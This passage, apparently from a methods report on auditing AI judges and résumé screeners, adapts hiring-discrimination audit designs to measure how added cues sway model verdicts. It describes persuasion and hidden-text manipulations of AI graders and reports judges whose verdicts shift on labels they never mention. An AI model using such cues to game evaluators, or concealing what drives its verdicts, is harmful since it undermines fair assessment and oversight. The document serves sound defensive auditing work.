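Ravikiran and Vohra tested models with sources at three levels of stated reliability, all of which endorsed the wrong option. Gemma-4-31B abandoned correct answers 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of the time as the stated reliability rose, while Qwen3-32B did so about 27% of the time at every level. A supposedly excellent source misled Gemma far more often than Qwen, but Qwen was more gullible in the sense that it trusted a poor source as readily as a good one. GPT-5.4 abandoned correct answers between 7% and 10% of the time, which could reflect well-founded confidence or stubbornness. The audit didn't measure the models' confidence, and the researchers accept that it cannot establish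 when deference is rational.

### Separating gullibility from reasonable updating

Low susceptibility is not enough, because an audit that rewarded only resistance would favour evaluators that never change their answers. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when a user asserted it and when a source described as trustworthy did. In half of the questions, the model had started out wrong and the asserted answer was right. Claude Opus 5 followed the user far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed the trustworthy source far less often (27% against 98%). Instructions to resist the user's opinions tended to make models less responsive to good sources as well.

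One way to isolate gullibility is to keep the evidence fixed and vary only how it is presented, so that an honest evaluator's judgment should barely change. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, presented the same opposing argument either as a user's objection to the model's answer or alongside that answer for comparison. Models accepted it more often as an objection. The user's endorsement might count as slight evidence, but most of the difference is hard to defend as reasonable updating. Shapira and colleagues varied the audience, telling the model that either the user or only an independent grader would see its answer. This made little difference, so the deference they observed was probably not an attempt to please the user.

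Another design keeps the request or claim fixed and varies the authority or reliability behind it. Roy and colleagues varied permissions, and Ravikiran and Vohra varied stated accuracy. In this design, the evaluator should be more likely to accept the request or claim when the authority or reliability behind it is greater. An effect of zero is a fault, whether the evaluator accepts everything or refuses everything.

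When the auditor knows the right verdict, the most informative design uses cues that point both ways. It reports how often the evaluator corrects a wrong verdict after a cue towards the right one, and how often it abandons a right verdict after a cue towards the wrong one. If the evaluator has good judgment, the first rate is much higher than the second. The rates are similar if it is gullible, because both are high, or if it is stubborn, because both are low. Kim and Khashabi also aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong starting answers, which stops a high starting accuracy from inflating the share of harmful reversals.

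This last design needs base items with known answers, such as Chen and Xiao's invented candidates. A bare instruction from a candidate is easier to test because it contains no evidence and has no authority. The auditor only needs to compare it with a placebo and decide in advance whether a lower score counts as a fault.

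## Making the two versions differ in one thing only

An auditor can attribute a changed verdict to a cue only if nothing else differed between the two versions. Early audits used live testers, who could never be matched perfectly, and any remaining difference could decide the outcome. If the white testers were slightly more at ease in interviews, the auditor would mistake the effect of that ease for discrimination.

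Written applications solve much of this problem, because the researchers write everything the employer sees. But employers can still draw different conclusions from the same line on different résumés. Neumark mentions studies of age discrimination that give older and younger applicants the same amount of experience. Ten years of work looks normal for a 32-year-old but odd for a 60-year-old, so the two résumés differ in more than age.

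### What else a name suggests

A first name that suggests race may also suggest how educated or well-off the applicant's family was. A foreign surname may suggest that the applicant is an immigrant, which might make an employer worry about language or work permits. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people what race they associated with different names. They were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among highly educated Black mothers (such as Jalen or Nia) than if it was more common among less educated ones (such as DaShawn or Tanisha).

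The researcher therefore has to choose between a name like DaShawn, which signals race clearly but may also signal class, and a name like Jalen, which carries less of a class signal but which some employers will not recognise as Black. If employers treated Jalen better than DaShawn, they might care about class, or they might not have realised Jalen was Black. Gaddis concludes that the results of correspondence audits probably depend on which names the researchers pick.

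Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) considered whether employers were responding to the social class that the names suggested, and found little evidence for this. But Crabtree and colleagues (2022) note that the case for names signalling only race has relied on demographic data about people with those names, and that few researchers have tested what else a name conveys. The 2004 result therefore shows that employers treated the two sets of names differently, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the difference was due to race alone.

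A cue can also stand out because it is unusual. In *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, Lahey and Beasley (2016) give the example of a résumé that lists the applicant's number of children. An employer learns that the applicant is a parent, but also that she doesn't know what belongs on a résumé. Lahey and Beasley advise researchers to abandon a study if its cue would not normally appear in an application. An auditor testing for manipulation can't follow that advice, because most manipulation cues are unusual. The best the auditor can do is make the comparison version unusual in the same way.

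### One résumé can drive the result

According to Lahey and Beasley, early studies often used only a few résumé templates, perhaps as many as eight, and assigned names to them by hand. Such a study can only show how employers treat the particular combinations of traits in those templates. If every applicant over 50 also has an employment gap of several years, the researcher cannot tell whether employers objected to the age, the gap or the combination. Lahey and Beasley recommend having a computer assemble each résumé at random, so that traits vary independently and the researcher can estimate the effect of each.

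An audit for manipulation that uses a single base item is weak because its result may depend on that item. Text that claims extra experience may help a thin résumé and do nothing for a full one. In that case, an auditor who tested only the thin résumé would correctly report a large manipulation effect for it, and one who tested only the full résumé would correctly report none. With many base items, the auditor can estimate an average effect and see which kinds of submission the added text helps.

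### What else added text changes

A name replaces another name of about the same length, but a manipulation cue usually adds text. This makes the submission longer and may change its tone or make it look more complete. Sometimes the added text also contains information that an honest evaluator should use.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. They then added persuasive text and asked 14 models to score the solutions from 0 to 5. They tested seven kinds of persuasion, including appeals to pity, expert approval, majority opinion, the evaluator's own earlier judgments, and fairness in return for effort. They wrote five versions of each kind, so the results are less likely to depend on one particular phrase. But they compared the scores only with those of the unaltered solutions,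 so the measured effect includes any effect that adding a neutral sentence would have had.

Length alone is unlikely to explain the larger score gains. If any extra sentence raised scores, all seven kinds should have done so, but some did so much less often than others. For the four main judges, Hwang and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each kind, one per judge and benchmark. Appeals to fairness raised the average score in 23 of them and appeals to earlier judgments in 22, but claims of majority support did so in only 11 and appeals to pity in seven. With Qwen 2.5 72B, appeals to earlier judgments raised scores by between 3.0% and 5.4% on every benchmark, while claims of majority support changed them by between −1.6% and 1.0%.

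The appeals to pity are a poor substitute for a placebo because they include an admission that the work has flaws, and a grader may reasonably lower the score in response. Hwang and colleagues report an average increase of 3.55% for appeals to earlier judgments, but they averaged only the comparisons in which the score rose, so even a cue with no effect would appear to raise scores.

### Adding a placebo to the 800 pairs

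In the earlier example, 30% of 800 submissions passed with nothing added and 33% passed with the manipulation cue. Suppose the auditor now makes a third version of each submission, with a placebo cue, and 32% of these pass. Adding neutral text has produced two of the three points. The manipulation effect, measured against the placebo, is one point:

$$33\% - 32\% = 1 \text{ percentage point}$$

That is a net gain of eight submissions. If the cue and placebo versions again disagree in 72 pairs, 40 of them favour the cue and 32 the placebo. McNemar's statistic falls from 8.0 to

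$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-32)^2}{72} \approx 0.89$$

and chance alone would produce a value this large about one time in three. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.1 to 3.1 points. The auditor still has good evidence that submitters gain from adding the text, but no longer has good evidence that the manipulation in it is what helps them.

The result also depends on the placebo. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one of which had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no information. It preferred the more elaborate answer every time, but padding an answer with obvious filler counted against it. If the auditor's placebo were filler that lowered the pass rate to 28%, the same manipulation cue would appear to raise the pass rate by five points instead of one.

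An auditor should try several placebos and report the cue's effect relative to each. One placebo might be dull but relevant, and another might sound substantial without adding anything. If the cue beats all of them, the auditor can be more confident that the manipulation matters. If the cue is hidden, at least one placebo should be hidden too, in case the evaluator penalizes any hidden text.

Some manipulations change the style of the whole submission, so the auditor can't just insert a sentence. A language model can rewrite the text, but it may also correct the grammar or tidy the layout. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying reward models (which score answers during the training of other models), addresses this by rewriting twice. To study confidence, for example, a researcher would have a model rewrite a confident answer in a hesitant tone, then rewrite the hesitant version in a confident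 one, and compare the two rewrites. Both have been through the model, so its unintended changes should cancel out on average. This works less well if the second rewrite introduces changes that the first did not.

### Swapping labels

When the cue is a label, such as a note that an expert wrote an answer, it is simpler to swap labels between two answers. The evaluator compares the answers with label A on the first and label B on the second, then compares them again with the labels reversed. Both comparisons use the same two labels and the same answers in the same order, so differences in quality, a preference for whichever answer comes first, and the effect of having labels at all should largely cancel out.

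Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied this design to GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, using 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of short stories. On the explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as dating from 2025 and the second from 1950, but 42% when the labels were swapped. That is a shift of 30 points, compared with 16 for Gemini. On the stories, the shift was 16 points for GPT-4o and four for Gemini. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" on the sources of two answers shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Neither judge ever mentioned the labels in its explanations.

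These shifts compare the best arrangement for an answer with the worst, so putting a favourable label on one answer and none on the other might produce only about half the shift. They are also net figures, so with 100 pairs, a shift of 30 points could mean that 30 verdicts changed in favour of the newer date, or that 40 did and 10 changed the other way. A shift of four points is weak evidence of an effect, because even if only four verdicts changed, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight.

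In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Their GPT-4o figures largely repeat the earlier ones, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. They reported average shifts of about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, although their detailed results for stories imply a somewhat lower average across all six kinds of label. The largest shift was 74 points, when Qwen3-235B chose between stories whose authors were labelled "educated" and "uneducated". On average, judges mentioned the label in only 2% of their explanations for stories and 10% for factual answers.

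These judges are all old models now, and some of the shifts may be reasonable. A factual answer from 2025 could well be more accurate than one from 1950, and an expert's answer more reliable than a stranger's. A shift is harder to justify for a short story, because the judge can assess the text directly. The low rate of acknowledgement matters whether or not the shifts are reasonable, because an auditor who relied on the judges' explanations would have missed most of the effect.

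The gender and ethnicity labels show why an auditor should check separately that the evaluator has read the cue. Neither label had a consistent effect. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the ethnicity label in 46% of its explanations but its choices shifted by only three points, so it had read the label and mostly ignored it. No judge mentioned the gender label, which leaves the auditor less sure why it had no consistent effect. The judges may have missed it, or they may have read it without saying so, since they often failed to mention labels that changed their verdicts. Asking them about the author's gender in a new session would help to settle this.

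*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) shows what can go wrong if the auditor only compares labelled text with unlabelled text. The researchers had five small open models judge 1,000 pairs of summaries, each pair similar in content. In one condition, labels attributed Summary 1 to a language model and Summary 2 to older software. In the others, the researchers reversed the labels, used credible-looking badges that conveyed nothing about quality, or left the labels out. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose Summary 1 when it gave a direct verdict.

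| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as AI | Labels reversed | Uninformative badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| **Zephyr-7B** | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The results with reversed labels are needed to interpret the first two columns, which alone would suggest that all five judges strongly favour text attributed to AI. Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr made the same split when the labels were reversed, so there is no sign that the labels' meaning affected their choices. Gemma's average across the two label orders is 90%, 36 points above its unlabelled result, and reversing the labels moved it only 10 points either side of that average. Most of its apparent preference for AI therefore came from the presence of labels, and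 the result with uninformative badges also suggests this.

Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and their counts don't always match their summary measures, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Two judges reached 100% in both label orders, which could hide a small effect of the labels' meaning. The placebo badges pushed Qwen strongly towards Summary 2, so a label that conveys nothing is not necessarily neutral.

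### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

An auditor might hope to avoid all this work by collecting a large number of ordinary verdicts and correcting for length or style statistically. Xu and colleagues prove that this is impossible under a standard model of pairwise judging, unless the analyst makes an assumption about quality that the verdicts cannot check. In their model, the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$, shown first, to answer $b$ is

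$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Each answer has a quality $\theta$, and $x$ is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge's taste for elaboration is $c$, and $\kappa$ is the advantage of being shown first.

Suppose the elaborate answer has a quality of 2, the terse one has a quality of 1, and $c$ is 1. Leaving position aside, the elaborate answer leads by 2. It would also lead by 2 if its quality were 3 and the judge had no preference for elaboration. The analyst can add any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer, subtract the same amount from $c$, and leave every predicted verdict unchanged. More comparisons don't help, because each answer always appears in the same style. The position effect doesn't have this problem, because the same answer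 can appear first in one comparison and second in another.

The solution is to give the judge the same content in both styles. The quality terms then cancel, and the judge's leaning towards the elaborate version is $c + \kappa$ when that version comes first and $c - \kappa$ when it comes second, which averages to $c$. Xu and colleagues tested this on four open models, using between eight and 40 base items in two styles each. They measured how much worse their statistical model fitted the verdicts when they moved $c$ by up to one unit from its best estimate and let the quality estimates adjust. When they ignored the pairing, the fit did not worsen in any of the 48 sets of verdicts, even though the largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. When they used the pairing, the gap between the best and worst fit in that range was 10.8 nats (units of log-likelihood) with eight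 base items and 172.7 with 40. A gap of 10.8 nats means that the best value of $c$ makes the observed verdicts about 49,000 times as likely as the worst value does.

Without pairing, the analyst has to make some assumption about quality, usually that it is unrelated to style, and that assumption can make the results worse. When Xu and colleagues corrected for length on summaries that people had also rated, the share of the best summaries they identified fell from 52% to 43%. People also tended to prefer the longer summaries, so the correction removed real differences in quality along with any bias.

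The same problem would affect a study of real résumés that contain hidden text, such as those Zhang and colleagues found. If these résumés scored higher than the rest, the text might have raised their scores, or stronger candidates might have been more likely to add it. To tell which, the researcher would need to score each résumé with and without the hidden text.

Pairing assumes that the two versions are equally good. That is reasonable in this experiment because the extra clauses were designed to add no content. If elaboration made an answer clearer, the paired analysis would count a deserved improvement as bias.

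### When the bundle is the treatment

Some manipulations can't be separated from their side effects. Flattery needs a warm tone, and bluffing needs a confident one. A placebo that copied the tone would copy part of the manipulation, and subtracting the placebo's effect would make the evaluator look safer than it is. Arguably, the auditor should instead treat the manipulation and its tone together as the cue and measure what a submitter gains by using it.

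Discrimination law offers some support for this view. Employers may not act on either dislike or stereotypes, so a court does not need to separate the two. Likewise, an examination board that wants to know whether cheating raises scores can use the full three points in the 800-pair example, because a candidate who adds the text gets all three.

The board would still need the placebo to decide how to respond. If two of the three points come from adding any text, a filter that removes manipulative instructions might leave most of the advantage in place. Honest candidates who write an extra sentence would gain too, and the board would be wrong to treat their higher pass rate as a sign of cheating. The auditor should therefore test the submission with nothing added, with the placebo and with the manipulation cue, and report both differences.

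Zhang and colleagues found that hidden lists of skills are much more common than hidden instructions. The most useful comparison for a hidden list may be the same list in plain view. If the evaluator scores both versions equally, hiding the list gives the applicant no extra advantage with the evaluator, though it may keep a human reader from questioning the claims. Removing hidden text would then do little good if applicants could make the same unverified claims openly.

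## Pass marks, unequal variance and bounded scores

A pass-or-fail verdict can mislead when one group varies more than the other, even if two versions differ only in the detail under test. Heckman and Siegelman raised this objection in 1993, and it applies to written applications as much as to live testers. Almost twenty years later, Neumark complained that the field had ignored it.

### How unequal variance imitates discrimination

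An employer sees part of an applicant's quality on the résumé and has to guess the rest. Let $X$ be the part on the résumé, which the auditor makes equal for everyone, and let $U$ be the employer's guess about the rest. The employer calls the applicant back if $X + U$ exceeds a pass mark $c$. If $U$ is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the callback rate is

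$$\Pr(X + U > c) = \Phi\left(\frac{X-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose employers hold groups A and B to the same pass mark and think equally well of them on average, but their guesses about applicants vary more for group B, with $\sigma = 1$ for A and $\sigma = 1.5$ for B. If the résumés fall one unit short of the pass mark, 16% of A's applicants and 25% of B's get a callback. If the résumés exceed it by one unit, the rates are 84% for A and 75% for B. An auditor would wrongly report discrimination against A after sending weak résumés, or against B after sending strong ones. Unusually generous and unusually harsh guesses are both more common for B, which helps its weak applicants and hurts its strong ones.

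Neumark simulated this case with 2,000 Black and 2,000 white applicants, about as many as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. He gave white applicants the larger variance and built in no discrimination. The standard analysis found an effect of about ten percentage points either against Black applicants or in their favour, depending on the strength of the résumés.

Neumark gives two reasons not to count it as discrimination when an employer avoids a group because its members seem unpredictable. To his knowledge, the law does not treat assumptions about variance as discriminatory, and he argues that the effect is mostly an artefact of the experiment. Real applicants range from weak to strong, but auditors usually send résumés from a narrow band of quality, and which group seems to be favoured depends on the band they choose.

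### Neumark's correction

The correction works because a larger variance also weakens the effect of qualifications. Suppose the auditor improves the weak résumés by one unit, which brings them exactly to the pass mark. Both groups now get callbacks half the time, so the rate has risen from 16% to 50% for A but only from 25% to 50% for B. In standard deviations, A has moved from −1 to 0 and B from −0.67 to 0. If a unit of qualification counts equally for both groups, B's standard deviation must be 1.5 times as large as A's. Multiplying B's starting point of −0.67 by 1.5 gives −1, the same as A's, so the employers attach no penalty to B.

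Neumark does this with real data for many qualifications at once, using a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows the variance to differ between groups. The method requires résumés that vary in quality, which most auditors avoid because they want equally qualified applicants.

The weak point of Neumark's method is its assumption that employers value the same qualifications equally for both groups. In the 2004 experiment, a stronger résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names much more than those with African-American-sounding names. Employers may have given Black applicants less credit for the same achievements, which would itself be discrimination, but the method attributes the pattern to a larger variance for Black applicants. The assumption can be partly tested, because a difference in variance should shrink the effect of every qualification in the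 same proportion. The 2004 data did not contradict this, but many of the effects were estimated imprecisely, so the test could have missed a fairly large violation.

Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten earlier studies, six on jobs and four on rental housing. The table shows some of the job results. Each gap is the group's callback rate minus the comparison group's, in percentage points, with the standard error in brackets.

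| Group and country | Original gap | Corrected gap | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Middle Eastern names, Sweden** | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| **Black-sounding names, US** | −3.0 (0.6) | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |
| **Indian names, Canada** | −5.6 (0.7) | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| **Pakistani names, Canada** | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| **Turkish names, Belgium** | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
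| **Malay names, Malaysia** | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

All 13 original job estimates showed discrimination, but only six of the corrected ones did. Of the other seven, four changed sign and three still pointed to discrimination but became too imprecise to be significant. For Pakistani names in Canada, one of those three, the gap hardly moved. The Malaysian result requires employers' guesses to vary nine times as much for Chinese applicants as for Malay ones, which is hard to believe. The correction more than doubled the gap in the 2004 experiment, but a 95% interval now runs from about −15 to +1 points.

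The housing results all held up. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mainly about whether a tenant can pay, which an enquiry can convey, whereas employers have to guess at much more. If they are right, the problem is smallest where the application contains nearly everything that matters to the decision-maker.

### A cue that only adds noise

The same argument should apply to AI evaluators, although what follows is inferred from the model, not shown by experiment. An AI evaluator doesn't have to guess about the applicant behind a submission, but its assessment of the submission still varies. A manipulation cue could raise that assessment, or it could make the evaluator's verdicts more erratic without raising them on average.

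The next table compares two invented cues. One adds 0.25 units to the assessed quality of every submission. The other doesn't change the mean but increases the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5.

| Quality of the submission | Pass rate with placebo | With the persuasive cue | With the noisy cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One unit below the pass mark** | 16% | 23% | 25% |
| **At the pass mark** | 50% | 60% | 50% |
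| **One unit above the pass mark** | 84% | 89% | 75% |

An auditor who tested only weak submissions would find that both cues raise the pass rate, and might conclude that the noisy one is slightly more persuasive. The noisy cue has no effect on submissions at the pass mark, because symmetric noise leaves their pass rate at 50%, and it lowers the pass rate of submissions above the mark.

A little extra noise in the assessments could produce an effect as large as the one in the 800-pair example, where the cue raised the pass rate from 30% to 33%. If all 800 submissions were of equal quality, a cue that widened the spread of assessments by 19% would have this effect without raising the average assessment. On stronger submissions with a pass rate of 70%, the same cue would lower the rate to 67%. A spread 6% wider than the placebo's would be enough to explain the difference between the placebo's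 32% pass rate and the cue's 33%.

The ambiguity may already affect published results. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, models answered questions after reading six responses attributed to other people, and six judges rated each answer with and without those responses in view. Seeing the responses tended to lower four judges' ratings when all six responses were correct and raise them when all six were wrong. The judges may have been reacting against the responses. But the answers written after correct responses were also better overall, so the extra material could have produced the same pattern just by making the ratings noisier, which would lower the ratings of good answers and raise those of bad ones. The researchers' statistical model lets the visible responses shift a judge's ratings but not make them noisier, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Noise is a poor explanation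 for the ratings of a fifth judge, Mistral-7B, which moved in the opposite direction.

Neumark could dismiss the effect of variance in hiring audits as an artefact because real applicants of every quality belong to each group. In a manipulation audit, however, submitters choose whether to add a cue, and those who expect to fail have the most reason to do so. If a noisy cue raises the pass rate of weak submissions from 16% to 25%, weak submitters really gain, and the evaluator really is susceptible. The gain is an artefact only if it is reported as though it applied to everyone.

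The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Averaging several independent judgments would reduce random noise and remove most of the gain it produces, but it would not remove the effect of a persuasive cue and could even make that effect more consistent.

### What repeated scoring can measure

Neumark had to infer the variance from the pattern of callbacks, but an auditor who can repeat each judgment can measure some of it directly. If the evaluator gives scores, the auditor can submit the placebo and cue versions many times each and compare the average and spread of their scores. A persuasive cue raises the average, and a cue that makes the scores noisier widens the spread. The auditor doesn't have to assume that qualifications count equally in both versions.

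But repetition measures only the variation between readings of one submission. Suppose an evaluator always gives the same text the same score, and a cue raises the scores of half the essays by half a point and lowers the rest by the same amount. Repeated scoring would show no noise for any essay, but the cue's effects would look like noise across the whole set. To detect this, the auditor needs several base items at each level of quality.

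*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen beforehand. The researchers asked eight models, all now old, to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, it was also told that the text was a revision. In a third, it was also given an attempt number and a previous score that they had drawn at random from below the pass mark. They repeated each combination of model, text, condition and temperature 100 times, making 192,000 calls in all.

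Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the previous score and the attempt number. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points (95% interval 0.25 to 1.14). The interval is wide, despite 8,000 calls to the model in each condition, because it reflects the variation between the 20 texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues had no placebo with an irrelevant number in the same place, so they attribute the fall to the whole block of added information, not to the previous score alone.

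Their results also show that the change in average score can be a poor guide to the change in pass rate. Llama-3.2-3B's average score fell by 0.25 points and its pass rate by 3.1 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's average fell by only 0.07 points, but its pass rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. Presumably more of Gemma's scores lay just above the pass mark, where a small drop was enough to turn a pass into a fail. An auditor should therefore report the outcome that the organisation uses, and the score as well if the evaluator provides one.

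### Scores with no room to move

Using scores avoids the problems of a pass mark, but a scale with a maximum can hide part of a cue's effect. If an evaluator would give an essay 4.8 out of 5 and a cue adds half a point to its assessment, the recorded score can rise by only 0.2. On an essay worth 3, the same cue adds the full half point. The auditor might conclude that the cue works better on weak essays, when the only difference is how far each score can rise.

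Noise near a limit also changes the average. Suppose a cue makes the assessment of the 4.8 essay swing up or down by 0.6. The evaluator records 4.2 half the time and 5 the other half, because the scale stops at 5, and the average drops to 4.6. Near the bottom of the scale, the same noise would raise the average. So a noisy cue can seem to help weak submissions and hurt strong ones even without a pass mark. *Systematic Measurement Error on Bounded Scales*, an online teaching text, notes that psychologists, economists and health statisticians use different names for this problem, though the mathematics is the same.

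Pass rates are bounded as well. With $\sigma = 1$, a cue that adds half a unit of assessed quality raises the pass rate from 40% to 60% for a submission just below the pass mark, but only from 2% to 7% for one that starts two units below it, even though the evaluator is equally susceptible in both cases. Comparing the two gains means taking a difference between differences, a method economists often use to evaluate policies. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews the problems with this method when outcomes are bounded. For yes-or-no outcomes, it recommends logit models, which work with odds instead of percentage points. These models are useful for an auditor who wants to know whether a cue sways the evaluator more on some submissions than on others, but the audit should still report percentage points because submitters care about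 them.

Kapetanovic and colleagues checked whether a ceiling could explain their results. Many of their texts initially scored close to 5, so any disturbance would have tended to lower the scores. The falls were somewhat larger near the top of the scale, though this pattern became uncertain once the researchers allowed for differences between models and types of task. They then looked only at the 60 combinations of model and text whose scores averaged between 3 and 4.5 before the model saw any previous score. The average fell in 50 of these, and the overall fall was 0.23 points, close to the fall of about 0.25 across all combinations. The ceiling may have contributed to the falls, but it cannot explain most of the effect.

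A ceiling is a bigger problem when an audit tests cues meant to raise scores, because it hides the effect instead of exaggerating it. GPT-4.1 gave one of the creative-writing texts an average of 5.00 when the prompt included no history, and 4.36 when it included a previous score. That text was well suited to detecting a fall, but it couldn't have shown a rise because its average was already at the maximum.

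### Finding out what the scores mean

An auditor who wants submissions at several levels of quality has to check that the evaluator can tell those levels apart. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* tested this with answers known to be right or wrong. Four small open models rated the answers from 1 to 5, with and without seeing the correct answer. When the models couldn't see it, right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, and only 73% of the right answers received a 4 or a 5. When they could, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

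The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings, and it passed the usual technical checks. They point out that these checks test only whether the calculation is stable, not how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones.

An auditor can gauge the size of a cue's effect by comparing it with the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. A cue that raised scores by 0.3 points would be worth about a fifth of that gap for judges without the correct answer, and about a tenth for judges with it. Judges who saw the correct answer separated right from wrong far better, but their scores for right answers could rise by only a tenth of a point. To test a cue meant to raise scores with such judges, an auditor should mostly use wrong or partly right answers.

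The check has to be repeated for each evaluator. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered study of essay scoring with 110,571 calls, the judges' correlations all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, although some judges were much harsher than others. Overall harshness doesn't affect a correlation, but it can put the same essay well above the pass mark for a lenient evaluator and well below it for a harsh one.

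### A rule for choosing base items

The auditor should choose base items by how the evaluator treats their placebo versions, not by how good they look to the auditor. In a pilot, the auditor submits each placebo version repeatedly and picks several items with pass rates near each of 20%, 50% and 80%. If the evaluator nearly always repeats its verdict on a given text, the auditor can instead group items of similar quality and use each group's pass rate. If the evaluator gives scores, the average placebo scores should also be further from the ends of the scale than the largest effect the auditor expects.

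The auditor should not reuse the sorting verdicts in the comparison. An item that failed its placebo test by chance will tend to do better next time whatever the auditor adds to it, and that improvement would look like an effect of the cue.

The auditor reports the manipulation effect separately for each band. A rise in all three suggests persuasion, while a rise in the lowest band, no change in the middle and a fall in the highest suggests noise. Anyone who needs a single figure for a particular employer or examination board should weight the bands to match the submissions it receives. Neumark and Rich make the same point about hiring studies, which would avoid the variance problem if their applicants matched the real range of quality. If the auditor expects mainly weak submitters to cheat, the figure for the lowest band is the better guide to what they would gain.

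## Ranking candidates side by side

When ten applicants clear the pass mark and an employer can interview only three, the evaluator has to compare them, either two at a time or in a longer list. A candidate's result then depends on who else applied and on details such as the order of the list and whether the evaluator may declare a tie.

### Forbidding ties

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a closing section on community work, activities and interests. This section suggested one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese), either openly or faintly, or suggested no background. Nine open-weight models compared each version with the same résumé without that section, in both orders.

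An auditor who forbade ties and compared other groups with Anglo candidates would have reported a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. But when the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent gap disappeared.

Forcing an evaluator to choose between two candidates magnifies small preferences. If it rates them as equal, a slight preference can decide every comparison. When the same models instead scored résumés out of 100, any general effect of background was smaller than 0.13 points.

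Under forced choice, the models picked the résumé with the extra section 64.8% of the time when the section suggested no background, and between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time when it suggested one. The neutral section acts as a placebo, so most of the advantage came from having an extra section at all. Suggesting a background reduced that advantage by between one and six points.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is right if someone reads it as a measure of how the models rate each group. But if an employer's system forbids ties, whatever breaks them affects both the employer and the applicants, so the forced-choice result is the relevant one for that employer.

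*BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forced choices also can't show how often an evaluator would have preferred to tie. An evaluator that picks the manipulated version over the placebo version in 60% of forced choices might have a real preference in every pair, for the manipulated version in 60% and the placebo in 40%. The recorded verdicts would look the same if it preferred the manipulated version in 20% of pairs, never preferred the placebo, and chose at random in the other 80%.

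### What a tie can hide

A tie may mean that the evaluator ignored the cue, or only that it misses small differences of any kind. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate had every relevant qualification of the other and up to three more. The models could choose a candidate or abstain. For the median model, 93% of errors were abstentions, not choices of the weaker candidate.

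A high rate of ties can make a model look better than it is if an auditor tests only equal pairs. On pairs made from anonymised real résumés, Llama 3.3 70B correctly abstained on 98% of the equal pairs, but it also abstained on 57% of the pairs in which one candidate was better.

Allowing ties didn't remove every demographic difference in this study either. When candidates were equally qualified, the models tended to choose women over men and Black candidates over white ones, whether or not they could abstain. This pattern differs from Chen and Xiao's, and the two studies used different models and signals, so neither supports a general rule about how allowing ties affects measured bias.

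To help interpret ties in a manipulation audit, the auditor adds a planted effect: some pairs in which one résumé has a single extra qualification. If the evaluator also rates those pairs as ties, its ties on the manipulated pairs are weak evidence that it resists manipulation.

### Scores, passes and comparisons

Roy and colleagues compared six response formats in the first half of their résumé-screening study. The formats were pass or fail, a five-point rating, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. For each of 14 jobs, they started with a résumé that had only the required qualifications, then removed up to three of those or added up to three preferred qualifications.

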